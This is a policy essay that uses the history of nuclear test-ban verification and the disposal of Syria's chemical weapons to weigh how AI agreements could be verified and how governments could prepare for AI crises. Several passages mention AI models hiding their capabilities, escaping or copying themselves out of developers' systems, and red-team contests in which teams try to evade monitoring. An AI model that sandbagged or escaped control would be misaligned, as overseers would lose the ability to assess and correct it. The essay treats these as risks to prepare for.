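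When the scientists met again in late 1959, they could not agree on what the new data meant. Barth, in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*, shows how each side derived its own formula for the magnitude M of an explosion with a yield of Y kilotons:

- American: M = 3.65 + log Y
- Soviet: M = 4.2 + ⅔ log Y

For a one-kiloton explosion, log Y is zero, so the formulas give magnitudes of 3.65 and 4.2. Because weaker earthquakes are much more common, this small difference had a large effect on estimates of how many earthquakes a year were stronger than a one-kiloton explosion. The Americans estimated 25,000, and the Soviet scientists eventually estimated 3,000. Every scientist sided with his own country, although the Americans disagreed among themselves about whether a ban was desirable. Barth found no evidence that the Soviet scientists doubted their own arguments or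 that the Americans had instructions to disagree.

### Project Vela

The US Defense Department started a research programme called Vela in 1959 to improve the detection of nuclear tests. National funding for seismology had been about $0.7 million a year. A government panel recommended $18 million, and the government spent it. Vela paid for about 125 stations around the world that recorded earthquakes and explosions in the same format, so researchers could compare the recordings. Researchers also found that placing instruments in deep boreholes made them five to ten times more sensitive.

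By 1962, better data had lowered the estimate of shallow Soviet earthquakes above magnitude 4.75 from 100 a year to about 40. American officials expected 10 to 15 events of that size to remain unidentified each year.

The most useful discovery came slightly too late for the treaty negotiations. Earthquakes send much stronger waves along the Earth's surface than explosions do, even when both send equally strong waves through its interior. Measurements published in June 1963, about six weeks before the final negotiations, showed a five- to tenfold difference. Further work turned this into a reliable test. Bullard (1966) concluded in *The Detection of Underground Explosions* that the technical basis for a wider ban now existed. By the early 1970s, it was clear that the number of Soviet and Chinese earthquakes that seismologists could not tell from five-kiloton explosions was about zero a year,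 compared with Romney's figure of 100 to 500.

### The gap in the 1963 treaty

Diplomats kept negotiating while the science improved. For nearly three years, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union paused their nuclear tests with no agreed way to check on one another. The Soviet Union ended the pause in September 1961 with a huge series of tests it had evidently been preparing for some time. The American weapons laboratories were not ready to resume testing, because the government had not even let them buy cable in case it looked like preparation for a test.

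The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 made both sides more flexible. President Kennedy asked for eight to ten inspections a year on Soviet territory, and Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered two or three. American officials thought seven automatic monitoring stations in the Soviet Union might be enough, but the Soviets would accept only three.

On 2 July 1963, Khrushchev said he would accept a nuclear test ban that left out underground tests. Negotiators met in Moscow on 15 July and agreed a text in ten days. The Limited Test Ban Treaty came into force in October. Its five short articles do not mention verification, because the parties assumed they could detect the banned tests from outside one another's territory.

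The treaty greatly reduced fallout but did little to slow weapons development. Over the next three decades, six countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests, about one a week.

Weak verification largely explains what the 1963 test ban treaty covered. It banned tests that countries could detect from abroad and left out those that seemed to require inspections. Doubts about monitoring also made it harder for a complete ban to win the two-thirds majority it needed in the US Senate.

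Politics also hindered a complete test ban. Kennedy and Khrushchev were only five to eight inspections a year apart, but seismology could not determine how much risk of cheating was acceptable. America's military chiefs supported even the limited treaty only if a large programme of underground testing continued. The science caught up in the late 1960s, but governments did not adopt a complete ban until 1996. Better seismology in 1963 would have helped Kennedy in the Senate, but he would still have faced generals who wanted to keep testing.

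The negotiators also missed a possible compromise. In 1960 both sides were willing to ban underground tests above seismic magnitude 4.75, though they disagreed about inspections and about a moratorium on smaller tests. American experts thought that magnitude corresponded to about 20 kilotons. At the site in Kazakhstan that the Soviet Union later used, it corresponded to only about 2.5 kilotons, so the limit would have been much stricter than the negotiators realised.

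### Measuring each other's explosions

In July 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. The United States appears to have chosen this limit to suit its weapons programme. According to *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993), the head of the US arms control agency had recommended 75 kilotons and President Nixon proposed 100, but the Defense Secretary insisted on 150. Seismologists could have monitored any of these limits from abroad.

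Both countries said they were observing the treaty from 1976, but the US Senate did not approve it until 1990. Opponents argued that American seismologists could not measure Soviet explosions accurately enough. The official uncertainty was a factor of two, so 95% of measurements of a 150-kiloton explosion would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Combining measurements from three independent kinds of seismic wave would have reduced the factor to 2<sup>1/√3</sup>, or about 1.5, and narrowed the range to 100 to 225 kilotons.

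A systematic error caused more trouble. Hot rock under the Nevada test site weakens seismic waves, so a formula derived from Nevada tests overestimates the yield of explosions where the rock is cooler. The formula gave 300 kilotons for an 80-kiloton explosion in Alaska in 1965. American officials knew about the problem but applied only about half the correction the data suggested for Soviet sites. From 1981 they repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, attributed incorrect claims of cheating to a failure to account for such differences between sites.

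President Reagan wanted to replace seismic measurements with a method called CORRTEX. Engineers lower a cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The explosion's shock wave crushes the cable, and they calculate the yield from how quickly the cable gets shorter.

In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union each measured an explosion at the other's test site, in Nevada on 17 August and at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan on 14 September. At Nevada, CORRTEX reportedly put the American explosion at 155 to 163 kilotons, above the legal limit, while Soviet seismologists measured 140. The difference was within CORRTEX's stated margin of error. *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations*, by Sykes and Ekstrom, used seismic waves to calculate 113 kilotons for the Soviet explosion, very close to the on-site measurements.

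The treaty came into force in December 1990 with new rules for on-site measurement. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* says the experiment made this possible, partly because scientists from the rival weapons laboratories worked together for the first time and came to trust one another.

Van der Vink and Paine are more sceptical. They argue that seismic methods would have been about as accurate as CORRTEX if the United States had used stations inside the Soviet Union and calibrated them with explosions of known size. CORRTEX also cannot detect a secret test, because someone has to drill a hole beside the bomb beforehand. Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, which had set up its own seismic stations in the Soviet Union, so he was not neutral. But Frank Gaffney, a former Pentagon official who opposed a complete test ban, wrote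 in 1988 that some of his former colleagues welcomed CORRTEX's limitations because they expected the time spent on it to delay such a ban.

### A monitoring network without a treaty in force

The 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty bans all nuclear explosions. *30 years later* (2026), by a campaigner at IPPNW, an international federation of doctors, notes that the treaty has still not come into force. Eight states whose ratification it needs, including the United States and China, have not ratified it, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

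The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty's monitoring network works even though the treaty is not in force. University of Alaska Fairbanks' *UAF installs final U.S. piece in nuclear treaty monitoring system* reports that the network is about 90% complete and will have 321 stations and 16 laboratories. The stations listen for seismic waves, underwater sound and very low-pitched sound in the air, and sample the air for radioactive material. But nobody has the legal power to order a short-notice inspection of a suspected test site until the treaty is in force, according to the Arms Control Association's *Reinforcing the Prohibition on Nuclear Explosive Testing and the CTBT* (2026).

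### Destroying Syria's declared chemical weapons

The United States had equipment to destroy Syria's chemical weapons before there was an agreement to use it. In early 2013, US Army engineers began designing a transportable plant in case the stockpile had to be destroyed abroad, and they had a working prototype by the summer. The plant mixed the chemicals with hot water or other liquids, such as sodium hydroxide solution, to break them down into much less toxic waste. The Army had already used this chemistry in permanent plants, so the engineers mainly had to make the equipment small enough to move.

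On 21 August 2013 an attack with the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus. The United States threatened air strikes. On 14 September it agreed with Russia, Syria's ally, on a plan to eliminate Syria's chemical weapons by mid-2014. Syria then declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the international ban.

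No country had agreed to host the destruction of the most dangerous chemicals, and Albania refused in November after public protests. The United States therefore installed two of its transportable plants on a cargo ship, the *Cape Ray*. Syria delivered the chemicals months late, and the last declared batch left the country on 23 June 2014. At sea in July and August, the crew treated 581 tonnes of a chemical used to make sarin and about 20 tonnes of mustard agent, together nearly half the declared stockpile. Commercial and government plants in several countries destroyed most of the rest, and plants in Finland and Germany disposed of the ship's waste.

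The engineers' head start probably saved several months, but the threat of force and Russian pressure produced the agreement. The equipment could not find weapons that Syria had not declared, and OPCW inspectors kept finding gaps in Syria's declaration. In April 2017 a sarin attack killed dozens of people in Khan Shaykhun, and a joint investigation by the United Nations and the OPCW held the Syrian government responsible. After that government fell in December 2024, the OPCW said more than 100 sites might have been involved in chemical weapons work.

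### Which nuclear inspection tools would work for AI?

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert nuclear material from civilian uses to weapons. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) looked for an AI counterpart to each of 24 tools the agency uses. She considered how complex each counterpart would be to build, whether it would need international cooperation, who would want it and how soon it could be ready. The table begins with three tools she discusses in detail and ends with two that show where the comparison fails.

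| Nuclear tool | AI counterpart | Krawec's feasibility rating | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database of public information | Database of model releases, research and chip shipments | High | Yes, for activity that leaves a public record |
| Voluntary reports by states | Reports by developers on compute, tests and incidents | Medium | Yes, if developers cooperate |
| Inventory of nuclear material | Confidential list of the hardware in a data centre | Low | Yes for chips, no for models |
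| Swabs for traces of nuclear material | None | – | No |
| Measurements of how enriched uranium is | None for a model's abilities | – | No |

Krawec's ratings mostly reflect how easy a tool would be to set up rather than how much it would reveal. Researchers could build the public database without anyone's permission, but a secret training run would not appear in it. The hardware inventory gets a low rating because no international authority can demand one, although it is probably the closest match to nuclear inspection.

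Suppose a nuclear plant has received 1,000 kilograms of uranium, shipped 600 and still holds 390. It has to explain what happened to the other 10. An inspector can do the same calculation with chips but not with an AI model, because copying a model leaves the original file unchanged and nothing is missing.

Nuclear inspectors can also wipe a surface and find microscopic particles left by past nuclear work. A data centre that trained a forbidden model and then deleted all its records might contain no comparable trace. Power readings would help only if someone had recorded them during the training.

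*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that checking an AI system's capabilities, unlike counting centrifuges, requires an inspector as capable as the system. This is too strong as a general rule, since a tester who couldn't break into a network can still see that a model has done so. The claim is more convincing for a model that may be hiding what it can do.

Baker and colleagues borrowed the IAEA's distinction between checking declared work and finding undeclared work, and applied it to AI. For inspectors in Syria, checking the declared chemicals was much easier than finding undeclared ones. Inspectors looking for hidden AI chips would not even have chemical traces to follow.

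Amodo, which builds verification equipment, presents Vela and the Joint Verification Experiment as models for AI. Vela supports the case for funding research before a treaty exists. But seismic waves from Soviet explosions reached instruments in Norway whether or not Moscow agreed. A training run sends no similar signal across borders, so an AI treaty could not rely on monitoring from abroad as the 1963 treaty did, except for rough checks such as the size of a data centre.

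The Joint Verification Experiment is easier to copy. Two governments could each run a training job of known size and check whether the other's instruments measured it correctly. This might reveal a systematic error, like the one caused by Nevada's hot rock, before either side accused the other of cheating based on faulty measurements. Like CORRTEX, though, it would test the instruments only on declared training jobs.

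## Who should build the tools now, and could building them do harm?

With Project Vela, the Pentagon took responsibility for improving the detection of nuclear tests before there was a treaty to verify. According to the Institute for Progress, no organisation has similar responsibility for making sure that verification tools for AI are ready if governments need them soon. Several think tanks and researchers have proposed ways to fill this gap and others like it.

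### Build capacity now, regulate later

Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, argue that governments should avoid heavy rules on AI for now and build up their ability to write and enforce good ones later. Both work at the think tank LawAI. They start from four assumptions:

- AI could change society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, and might do so within ten years.
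- Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do or how best to manage them.
- A technology with major military uses will eventually need some government oversight.
- Building the institutions for that oversight takes years.

Winter and Bullock therefore recommend measures that would be useful in most futures and place little burden on developers. These include confidential reports to the government, protection for whistleblowers, government testing, better security against theft and faster hiring. They estimate that a reporting rule proposed under President Biden would have required about five companies to send one email every few months. They also suggest a "reserve corps" of private-sector experts whom the government could call in during an emergency.

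The strategy is "radical" because Winter and Bullock want governments to spend almost without limit on it. They argue that a measure is worth paying for even if it has a 95% chance of achieving nothing. On that reasoning, a $100 million programme with a 5% chance of working pays off if success would prevent more than $2 billion in damage, which is only twice the $1 billion threshold that American bills use to define a catastrophe.

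But the same reasoning would justify almost any programme, so it does not help a government choose between programmes. Skilled people are also scarcer than money. So few people work on AI verification that a new project would probably have to take some of its staff from an existing one.

### A consortium for verification

The Institute for Progress has a more detailed plan for verification technology. CAISI and the AI industry would jointly lead an AI Verification Consortium, which would decide what it wants to be able to verify and by when, give grants to engineers, and coordinate three kinds of project.

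The first project is a set of shared testbeds where engineers could test verification equipment and try to break it. The cost of hardware is a major obstacle for small teams. One advanced AI server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, a full rack more than $3 million, and an ideal cluster for building prototypes might cost tens of millions. The institute hopes AI and cloud companies will supply much of the hardware.

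The consortium would also run prize competitions. Small prizes would suit well-defined problems, such as detecting training that an operator has disguised as everyday use. An earlier industry-funded competition, ZPrize, paid out more than $4 million for faster zero-knowledge proofs. Average speeds improved by a factor of 2.3 to 11.3, depending on the category.

A larger contest would give each team a small cluster and a budget. The teams would make mock agreements, such as a ban on training, and win prizes for cheating without getting caught or for proving that another team had cheated. This would give engineers much better feedback than they get from testing their own equipment, though the institute accepts that no contest could match an attack by a hostile intelligence agency.

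Finally, the consortium would build a fully verifiable data centre to find out whether the separate devices work together at a reasonable cost. The institute gives no price for it, but cites the research organisation RAND's estimates for a different kind of data centre, one that protects models from theft by foreign governments. That would cost $37–50 million for a proof of concept and $277–345 million for a larger version. The institute wants to keep the two facilities separate because verification equipment could give thieves new ways in.

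American leadership could bring competing companies together, but it might also make other governments trust the technology less. The institute thinks speed matters more than foreign trust at this stage. That is reasonable for prototypes, but a rival state would probably want to take the final equipment apart or build its own.

### Mandates, plans and rehearsals

Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues are more pessimistic about international agreement in their Chatham House paper, *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026). They think rivalry between states may rule out rapid progress until a crisis occurs, so they recommend preparing for one, an approach they call second-best.

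They would give government AI institutes a formal role in responding to crises and the money to perform it. Each country would also define in advance the conditions that trigger its emergency powers. Once those conditions occurred, officials could demand data quickly, impose temporary restrictions and alert other countries. Courts and strict transparency rules would limit how officials used these powers.

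Giving testers a crisis role could reduce their access to models. UK AISI gets early access because developers cooperate voluntarily, and they might share less with an institute that could shut them down. A government could avoid this by having the institute advise and another body give the orders. That body would have to take the advice seriously, which apparently did not happen with CAISI's findings in June.

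Wilkinson and colleagues also want diplomats to draft agreements before they are politically possible. The United States led the drafting of a Montreal Protocol amendment on hydrofluorocarbons years before states agreed in 2016 to limit these gases. A draft on AI would need separate modules, since nobody knows which kind of crisis would prompt states to return to it.

*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) proposes a registry of written crisis plans. An independent panel would write the scenarios. Developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would then each state what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. A public authority would check the plans for gaps and conflicts.

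Suppose a cloud provider plans to suspend a developer's account within an hour of a serious alert, while the developer plans to investigate using monitoring tools that run on that account. Either plan might work alone, but together they would leave the developer unable to see what its model was doing. Officials could find this conflict by comparing the two plans.

A company might file an impressive plan and then ignore it. Mengesha suggests that companies could deposit money that they would forfeit if they failed to act when the conditions they had set occurred. Companies are likely to resist, because vague commitments leave them more room to bargain with regulators.

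Drills would test the plans and update the scenarios. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend table-top exercises, in which participants talk through an invented crisis. These take little more than a few days of people's time. An exercise in Australia might have revealed that a company with urgent news about Medicare did not know whom to contact.

### How to choose what to build first

The Institute for Progress judges near-term policies by five criteria. A policy should:

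- target only activities that could lead to serious and irreversible harm
- slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible
- be cheap, or useful even if the feared risks turn out to be small
- avoid putting cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage
- avoid creating a regulatory system that someone is likely to misuse

These criteria are good for rejecting bad ideas, but many tools would pass. Four further questions can put those in order:

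1. How much of the tool could a government build after the crisis began? Only the slow parts have to exist beforehand.
2. In how many different crises would it help?
3. What would it cost in money and skilled people, including upkeep?
4. What harm could a careless or hostile official do with it?

We can apply the second question to five hypothetical crises: a commercial model turns out to be very good at hacking, a model helps someone make a biological weapon, an unreleased model escapes its developer's control, an open-weight model proves dangerous, and a rival country seems to be breaking an agreed limit. The table compares three tools.

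| | Isolated test site with staff | Chip register | Power to order a shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to build | Years | Months to write the rules, years to cover most chips | Months for procedures; the law could take days or years |
| Crises in which it helps | 4: all except the rival country | 3: escaped model, open-weight model, rival country | 3: hacking, biological weapon, escaped model |
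| Cost | $155–275 million to set up, $67–155 million a year | No published estimate | Mostly staff time |
| Harm if misused | Low, but a thief could take attack methods or models | Medium: it shows who has how much compute | High: officials could shut down a company they dislike |

The test site comes first because it helps in the most crises, takes years to build and gives officials little power over anyone. The cost figures are the Federation of American Scientists' estimates for an enlarged CAISI, so they cover more than the site. If Congress offers only $20 million a year, the site is unaffordable and the register comes first.

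The register and the shutdown power each help in three crises. The register ranks higher because officials cannot easily recover years of missing sales records, whereas legislators can quickly pass a well-drafted shutdown power when the public demands it. Before that power exists, a government could compile emergency contacts and rehearse a shutdown with willing companies.

This ranking treats the five crises as equally likely and equally bad. Someone who thinks a rival country is the main danger would put the register first. The counts are rough too, since a register would find a large operator running an open-weight model but probably not someone running it on a few chips at home. Still, the method makes clear what people disagree about, and a government could repeat it with its own list.

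### Tools that age, and crises that nobody expected

AI changes quickly enough to make some preparation useless, as UK AISI found with its cyber tests. Legal definitions also become outdated, and Winter and Bullock give the example of California's SB 1047, which covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Months after the legislature passed the bill, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model. The final training run for the model it was built on had apparently cost less than $6 million. That figure leaves out earlier experiments, so it exaggerates how far costs had fallen, but the new model would still have been below the bill's threshold.

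Winter and Bullock propose letting a regulator update such definitions, because amending a law takes much longer. A government can also spend more of its money on things that remain useful when the test questions change, such as a secure building, an access agreement and an experienced team. From the start, the budget has to include money for replacing outdated tools.

The next crisis may also need a tool that nobody has listed, and no ranking of tools can solve that problem. Mengesha mentions a model that copies itself out of its developer's systems but cannot improve itself, which would leave officials unsure how serious the danger was. General preparation can help, as South Korea's approval procedure for test kits did with both Zika and COVID-19, but it helps less when the threat is completely unfamiliar. Exercises should include some crises for which no existing tool works, so that officials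 practise borrowing staff and powers from elsewhere.

### Would officials use a tool because they have it?

A regulator with new staff and powers may look for reasons to use them. Winter and Bullock accept this risk, but reply that most of their proposals are for gathering information or expertise and give officials little power to abuse. They also want elected politicians to supervise the agencies. Bullock (2026) adds that if the public suddenly demands regulation, companies may come to prefer a capable government because it could act in a more targeted way.

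The June restriction supports that reply, because the Commerce Department acted even though it lacked a suitable tool. This is only one case, but it suggests that keeping a government unprepared is a poor way to restrain it.

Supervision by politicians is a weaker safeguard when the politicians themselves misuse the tool. A reader of Bullock's article said that a Supreme Court ruling of 29 June had ended the political independence of the Federal Trade Commission, which regulates technology companies. If presidents can replace an agency's leaders at will, the agency may struggle to resist pressure to punish a particular company.

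Monitoring could also concentrate power even if nothing were shut down. A government that combined a chip register with cloud companies' customer records would know a great deal about who was building what. Private control is risky too, because if the largest AI companies led the verification consortium, they might design equipment that suited their own data centres and was too expensive for smaller rivals.

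Winter and Bullock leave broader emergency powers out of their plan because of the danger governments pose. They also suggest that the law should let officials use only AI systems that refuse illegal orders. Wilkinson and colleagues, by contrast, want governments to agree on limited emergency powers in advance. The June case supports a version of their view, because officials already had a broad power with few checks. A narrow power with court review would be safer, but only if Congress also stopped officials from using export law to get around it.

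A rule's design can also limit abuse. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, compares two ways to slow AI development. The government could make every developer spend a fixed share of its compute on serving customers, or limit the risk each company may create, as judged by outside assessors. The group thinks the second would work better if used in good faith. However, a government could more easily use it to punish one company, because nobody could prove that an assessor's judgement was biased. A fixed share applies equally to every developer, and cheating is easier to prove.

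For equipment that monitors chips, the best protection is to collect as little data as possible, for example only hashes, so that it matters less who controls the equipment. Smaller companies and outside researchers should also have seats in any consortium that sets the standards.

### Is preparation an excuse for delay?

A government that does not want to act can order another study or pilot instead. The AI Futures Project argues that the United States could already make its own companies slow down with "essentially no further preparation". The simplest method would be to require them to use all their compute to serve customers, leaving none for training. Auditors inside the companies, protected whistleblowers and harsh penalties would enforce the rule.

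Inspectors could already enforce domestic rules, so lack of technology is a poor excuse for refusing to act at home. The AI Futures Project is less confident about an international limit. It thinks that without preparation, each country might have to shut down most of its AI chips to convince the other that it is complying. Preparation would make a limit much less disruptive, even where the limit could be enforced without it.

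The forecasters disagree about whether companies should slow down sharply now, but they all support starting with a moderate version. For example, developers could spend 5–20% of their compute on safety research and publish the results. The government could also choose auditors and decide what access they would have. A pilot like this avoids much of the conflict between preparing and acting, because it does some good immediately and officials learn from it which rules companies can evade.

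Radical optionality is more vulnerable to this objection because Winter and Bullock don't say clearly when waiting should end. They say stronger regulation could become necessary if transformative AI is imminent and serious dangers are appearing, but officials could argue for years about whether those conditions have been met. A government that adopts their plan should specify which test results or incidents would make it reconsider, and set a date to do so even if none occurs.

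### What has begun since July 2026?

Few of these programmes have visibly started since AI company employees published their statement, and some relevant work began earlier. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) says that in June it announced AI Forge, a research programme with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The programme works closely with CAISI and aims to make AI more reliable, understandable and secure in high-stakes settings. This is useful, but it is not the verification programme that the Institute for Progress wants NSF and DARPA to fund.

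Founders Pledge, a philanthropic organisation, made five grants in the first half of 2026, some to help regulators test models. It says CAISI, UK AISI and the EU's AI Office need outside contractors or experts even for their basic duties.

Diplomacy has moved further. At a summit in Beijing in May, the United States and China agreed to hold new talks on AI safety (Chow, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, 2026). Former American officials told Chow that such talks could give Washington insight into China's progress and weaknesses. The two sides discussed AI during trade consultations in September, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). They then agreed in Washington to set up a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The next talks are due in November, according to Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026).

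The channel is still mostly a promise. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wants each side to be able to warn the other quickly about serious incidents involving its models. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that neither government has said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning. A delay like the one over the Medicare breach could be far more dangerous between two nuclear powers.

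The Institute for Progress wants the two governments to use the dialogue for preparation too. They could compare guidelines for managing fast-improving AI and discuss which verification methods each would accept. Neither step would commit them to a limit, and engineers would learn which designs might satisfy both sides.

### Who would maintain the tools between crises?

Mengesha explains that preparation tends to decay because the benefits of a working warning system are spread across society, while a few companies and agencies bear the costs. Without steady funding and skilled analysts, continuous monitoring turns into occasional checks that come too late to warn anyone. Philanthropists can pay for the first version of a tool, but few will want to keep funding it for a decade.

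In the United States, CAISI is the obvious agency to take charge of tests and could help lead the verification consortium, if it had a larger budget and a permanent head. BIS would be well placed to run a chip register because it already handles export licences. Wilkinson and colleagues suggest that the international network of government AI institutes could host a cross-border rapid-response team. The network has ten members but does not include China, so it could not replace the channel between Washington and Beijing.

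The best way to maintain these tools is to use them routinely, as it was for the skills of the bank examiners who ran the 2009 stress test. Staff at an AI test site would stay in practice by testing each new model, and staff running a chip register would do so by recording each sale. Nobody uses a shutdown procedure in ordinary times, so it needs a named official who must run a drill at least once a year and update the phone numbers afterwards.
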